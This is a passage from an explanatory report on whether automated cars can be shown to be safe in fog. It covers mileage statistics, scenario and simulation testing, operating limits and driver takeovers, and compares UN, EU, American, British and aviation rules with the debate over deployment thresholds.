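Waymo could also perform poorly in fog without much effect on its overall rate. Suppose its injury-crash rate in fog were ten times its average, or 6.7 per million miles, well above the average human rate. With 0.5% of miles in fog, its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70, and the reduction would still be 81%.

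Pausing the service in bad weather makes the comparison less fair, because the human benchmark still includes crashes in that weather, but the effect on the overall rate is small. In the federal figures, about 0.5% of American crashes happen in low visibility and about 12% in bad weather of any kind. Even if Waymo had never driven in bad weather, removing all bad-weather crashes from the human benchmark, but none of the miles, would lower the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to about 80%.

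Pausing has a much larger effect on what can be learned about fog from the figures. A fleet that stops whenever fog forms has no crashes in fog, so its record can't show whether its sensors could have coped. Pausing may still be the right decision, but some passengers will then drive themselves or hail a car with a human driver, and any crashes they have will count towards the human rate. Waymo's published mileage files divide its driving by location but not by weather or hour, so outsiders can't work out how much of it took place in poor visibility.

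## What safety-critical deployment requires

A company would need decades to drive enough miles in fog to prove that its cars are safe there, because fog and fatal crashes are both rare.

### Proof by driving

Suppose an automated driving system has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it covers n miles without one is e^(−λn). If it has covered n miles without one, any rate that would have made this less than 5% likely is hard to believe. The highest rate that remains plausible satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = 2.996 and

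upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the bound holds with 95% confidence.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to American roads for RAND. Human driving there resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

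A fleet that has had a few deaths can still pass if it drives farther. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare independent events, gives these distances:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to match the human rate |
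|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Even a safe system can, by chance, fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 22% for a system with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

If fog makes up 1% of driving, a fleet has to drive 27.5 billion miles to collect 275 million miles in fog. Ten thousand robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 55 years. At the same share, Waymo's 271 million miles up to June 2026 would include about 2.7 million in fog, a hundredth of what the test requires. The calculation assumes that people are no more likely to die per mile in fog than in other conditions. If they are twice as likely, half the distance is enough, but the American crash figures aren't sufficient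 to determine whether they are.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because companies update their software often and retraining a network can add misses as well as remove them. Strictly, the count of miles must restart with each new network. Engineers can argue that an update changed little that matters, but then the proof depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

### Injuries, scenarios and simulation

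Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths because they are more common. In 2015, Americans had 1.12 deaths but 78 injuries per 100 million miles, according to RAND testimony. By the rule of three, 3.8 million foggy miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. If 1% of miles are foggy, that requires 384 million miles in total, which large fleets can drive.

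Using injury data to estimate deaths also requires assuming that the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for machines as for people. That assumption may not hold in fog. American crashes in low visibility kill about twice as many people per crash as crashes in general, so the usual ratio would underestimate deaths in fog.

Near misses are even more common, but they are a poor guide to perception errors. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian at the last moment leaves a record. If its detector misses the pedestrian and the pedestrian steps out of the way, the car may record nothing unusual.

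Scenario testing breaks driving into situations and adds up their risks:

crash rate = Σ f_s·p_s

Here f_s is how often situation s occurs per mile, and p_s is the probability that the car crashes in it. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian on an unlit, foggy road once every 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs of this situation without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the car hits at most one such pedestrian in 1,000. The car would have to drive about 300 million miles on the road to meet 3,000 such pedestrians.

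That saving depends on knowing f_s and on a list of situations that omits nothing important. The runs must also differ in the ways real encounters do. Three thousand runs with the same dummy in the same coat mostly show that the car can detect that dummy, but the detector may still miss a pedestrian in a different coat in every frame.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes collision-avoidance requirements for fully automated vehicles. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If another car cuts in travelling 60 km/h slower, the automated car must avoid a collision when at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact, which corresponds to a gap of 27 metres.

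The cut-in thresholds apply in all environmental conditions, but only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At that closing speed, it would have been 39 metres away. In dense fog, it might not have been visible at that distance, and the manufacturer would then have no duty to meet the threshold.

Simulation can run far more scenarios than a test track. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations much more often than real traffic does, then corrected the results for how rare those situations are. This sped up testing of how a car responds to other vehicles by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, but it doesn't establish whether a camera can detect those vehicles through fog.

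To test perception, a simulator has to produce sensor data that makes a network miss the same things it would miss in real fog. This is hard. Networks that Mohamed and Huang trained on simulated fog improved in simulated fog but not in real fog, so a network could also pass a simulated fog test and still fail in real fog. Engineers can check the simulator by repeating some of its runs on a track, but only for conditions they can recreate there.

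Consumer tests now include some poor-visibility conditions. For 2026, the European rating programme Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", which are variations on its standard crash-avoidance tests. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* lists rain, fog, dirt, sun and headlight glare, and darkness at 1 lux among them. Manufacturers often use data from public roads as evidence for the perception layers, whereas the layers for decisions and control generally require a track test. Road data is more varied than track-test data, but harder for an outsider to reproduce.

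### Operating limits in patchy fog

If a company can't prove that its cars are safe in fog, it can try to keep them out of fog by excluding it from their operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which an automated system is designed to work. When the system can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which the EU regulation defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

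The manufacturer first has to define the visibility limit. "No fog" is too vague, because visibility of 900 metres and of 40 metres both count as fog. At 80 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 68 metres to stop. A dark coat in front of a dark hedge can fade below the human contrast threshold at half the meteorological optical range, so a cautious limit at this speed would be twice the stopping distance, or about 140 metres. A draft from the European Commission (2021) would have required manufacturers to state a minimum range of vision in fog. The adopted regulation lists fog and mist among the conditions that a system must recognise, but leaves the boundaries to the manufacturer.

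A single visibility figure can't describe patchy fog. Visibility may be 300 metres at one bend and 40 metres at the next, so a car can go from within its operating limit to far outside it in a few seconds.

The car then has to detect that it is leaving the domain. A check that compares lane markings 20 and 50 metres ahead can't measure a fog bank 150 metres away. The EU regulation requires systems to anticipate exits from the domain. In fog, this would probably require forecasts, roadside sensors or reports from other cars. These may be too coarse for a fog bank a few hundred metres long, since a weather station several kilometres away can report clear air while the bank lies across the road.

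Slowing down takes distance too. Suppose a car at 80 km/h enters a fog bank where it can detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and braking, its safe speed there is 52 km/h. If the degradation check takes two seconds to respond, the car covers 44 metres before it brakes and another 36 metres while slowing to that speed. It therefore travels 80 metres above the safe speed, nearly three times its detection range.

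A car may leave a short fog bank soon after its automated system switches off. If the system switched off at 140 metres of visibility and on again at 141, small changes in visibility would make it switch repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by requiring, say, 200 metres of visibility for a full minute before the system resumes, although it will then be used less.

Stopping in fog is also dangerous, because an automated car that stops may be hit from behind. Suppose a human driver following at 80 km/h first sees the stopped car at 50 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the driver hits it at 62 km/h. If the automated car had continued at 30 km/h, the driver could have slowed to its speed with about 13 metres to spare. Pulling off the road would be safer than either, but many roads have no hard shoulder.

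Under the EU regulation, a system that reaches the boundary of its domain must stop in the safest possible place, with the aim of braking no harder than 4 m/s². A manufacturer could reduce the need for such stops by including moderate fog in the domain at a lower speed. The car could then drive slowly to an exit if its perception works well enough at that speed.

Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a case in which 20 Cruise robotaxis lost their connection to the remote-operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. A fog bank could have a similar effect on a fleet whose cars all stop at the same visibility limit.

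### Handing control to a driver

A car with a driver's seat can also prompt the person in it to drive. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping, which lets a driver stop supervising on roads without pedestrians and with a barrier between the two directions. If environmental conditions no longer allow the system to operate, it must immediately issue a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. The demand suspends whatever the driver was doing on the car's own screens, and the warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

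In experiments, the average takeover is faster than that, but the slowest are not. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier studies, mostly of urgent takeovers, in which the average was about 3 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, but they don't necessarily respond well.

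Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking over from the automated system. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 780 to 890 metres in that time, which could be the whole length of a fog bank.

When an automated car hands over control because of fog, the driver has to start driving when the road is hardest to see. A driver who has been reading, and so did not see the fog thicken, has to find the lane and the car ahead in a low-contrast view, and may overestimate the distance to that car. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested 76 people in a simulator and found that takeovers were slower and worse in fog and snow than in clear weather. Simulated fog poses no real danger, so it is hard to say how large the difference would be on a road.

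An automated car reacts faster than a person, so it can drive safely at speeds that are too high for a human driver. If obstacles are detectable at 60 metres and the car hands over control at 90 km/h, the driver can't stop in time. The car travels 75 metres during a three-second takeover alone. The system should slow to a speed that is safe for the driver before it hands over control.

The system must therefore keep driving in the fog that triggered its request for help. Suppose visibility falls steadily from 200 to 50 metres over half a kilometre, and the system can cope down to 100 metres. At 80 km/h, the car travels 222 metres during the ten-second wait, and visibility drops by 67 metres. The system must therefore request help when visibility is 167 metres, while it can still see well. If the fog begins abruptly, no such margin is enough.

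The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles allows a vehicle with both manual and automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill. This prevents hurried takeovers, but a stopped car is still a hazard.

### United Nations and European rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The same provisions appear in two regulations, each under a different treaty. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

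Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (UN, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. An official involved in the work told AFP that it should enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global rules by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must describe the weather and lighting in which a system is to operate. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft contained no numerical performance limits, so it set no minimum distance for detecting a pedestrian in fog. It required evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring after deployment.

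This flexibility makes sense because a fixed distance would suit only one speed and one kind of road, and a slow shuttle may need much less than a motorway car. But it relies heavily on the authority that judges the safety case to notice if the evidence for fog is thin. Draft amendments are expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

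Regulation 157, the older lane-keeping rule, requires the system to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead. At the rule's original limit of 60 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 40 metres, which is within that range. *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, notes that an amended version allows 130 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes about 120 metres even with braking at 6 m/s², so a fast system needs a much longer detection range.

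China has gone beyond adopting the global text with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If the person in the driver's seat fails to take over, the car must manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

The new global rules don't cover driver assistance. Separate UN rules allow for assistance systems that may not recognise some environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to remain in control at all times. This standard is much weaker than the EU's, which requires an automated system to recognise fog. The weaker standard matters if the driver relies on a warning that the system can't give.

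### American, British and aviation requirements

The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems when Sidley published its analysis in March 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and the American vote for the global rules doesn't change domestic law. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA had asked for comments on the draft, including on conflicts with existing American standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

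As issued in 2024, NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking requires new models of ordinary cars to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness from September 2029. Its tests don't include fog.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027 and to allow commercial pilots earlier. The act gives no figure for visibility, so what it requires in fog will depend largely on the detailed rules and on how an authority decides what a careful driver would do.

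ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it requires developers to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones. Fog is a typical "triggering condition", the standard's term for something in the surroundings that exposes a weakness. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

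In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean studied how to certify neural networks, using the example of a network that finds a runway in a camera image. Under the second edition of EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, developers should define the operating conditions, show that the training and test data cover them, and monitor whether the inputs stay within them. The guidance is not legally binding, although EASA proposed more formal provisions in late 2025.

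Safety-critical deployment requires much the same steps for aircraft as for cars, but aircraft have a better fallback when visibility is poor. On a standard instrument approach, a pilot who can't see the runway or its lights at the decision height, often 60 metres above the ground, climbs away and tries again or diverts. Airports also measure visibility along the runway, and crews carry fuel for a diversion. A car in a fog bank usually has no measurement of visibility on the road ahead and no clear space to retreat to.

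### Fewer deaths or a stricter test

Even with perfect evidence, people would disagree about how safe is safe enough. Some argue that a system should be on the road once it causes less total harm than the drivers it replaces. Others argue that a new kind of error needs a stricter test, particularly if other road users can't predict it or if different people bear the risk.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that automation moves human error from driving to programming, where it stays hidden until a situation exposes it. Her examples include a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The robotaxi's model had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed the real position.

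Cummings also argues that a network's probability estimates can't replace judgement under uncertainty, because the network can't assess whether its guess is good enough. She wants regulators to set operating limits and stop leaving safety decisions to industry, but she doesn't want a ban or a pause.

Her article came out before Waymo published its large driverless mileage, and parts of it now look too pessimistic. Networks do have difficulty detecting when their estimates are unreliable, but one fleet has still had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same surface streets. Her point about unpredictability is more convincing, because a low average crash rate in mostly clear weather doesn't show how well the same network will perform in fog.

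The case for early deployment rests on the people who die in ordinary crashes while automated cars are held back, and whose deaths don't appear in any report on automated cars. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in most of its scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

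This conclusion depends on how deployment affects later progress. If self-driving cars improve faster because they are on the road, early deployment has a second benefit. If an early series of strange crashes turns the public against them, it could delay a much safer system. The conclusion also depends on which drivers the cars replace. A system slightly safer than the average driver may be less safe than the sober taxi driver it replaces, because the average includes drunk drivers.

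A lower total can also hide a transfer of risk. Take these invented numbers for the same amount of driving:

| Deaths | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 40 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

Total deaths fall by 24%, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by a fifth, and many of them get no benefit from the cars. Human driving also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and blocking the cars would mean 24 more deaths. Whether this justifies six more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists is a moral question that can't be settled with crash data. In Waymo's figures, pedestrian injuries fell by 93%, so this shift in risk doesn't seem to have happened there, at least in the conditions in which its cars drive.

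The unpredictability of a network's errors is partly a separate harm. A road worker who puts on reflective strips expects to be safer, but two of the three cars that IIHS tested didn't brake at all for a dummy wearing them. People can learn to take more care in fog because drivers see badly in it, but they can't easily learn which clothes a particular network misses, and an update may change which ones it misses. If automated cars still kill fewer pedestrians, though, it is hard to see why unpredictability alone should outweigh the lives saved. It is a stronger reason to test for strange failures and publish the results than to keep a safer car off the road.

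European rules already contain elements of both views. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests an overall criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, which at an average of 50 km/h would be a little under a third of the death rate per mile for human drivers in the US. Regulation 157 is stricter. It requires the manufacturer to show that risk doesn't rise overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so a large gain in clear weather can't offset a loss in fog.

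It is difficult to prove that a system meets the stricter test. Requiring mileage evidence for every rare condition would amount to a ban, since fog alone could take 27.5 billion miles. Scenario tests and simulation make proof feasible, but their results are only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind them.

Operating limits remove some of the disagreement, because a company can deploy a car that drives well in clear weather but badly in fog, and stop it when there is fog. Someone who cares only about total harm should usually support this too, unless the stranded passengers would drive themselves and drive worse than the car would. The disagreement remains for conditions that the car fails to recognise or that nobody thought to exclude.

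The choice of human benchmark matters especially in fog. If motorway traffic at 110 km/h slowed by 12%, as American freeway traffic does in low visibility, it would still travel at 97 km/h. If obstacles are detectable at 50 metres, an alert driver can stop in time only at speeds up to about 62 km/h, and an automated car with a 0.3-second reaction time only up to about 82 km/h. An automated car at 90 km/h could therefore be safer than the average driver and still be unable to stop before hitting an obstacle it detects. It would fail the British standard, because a careful driver would have slowed down much more or left the motorway.
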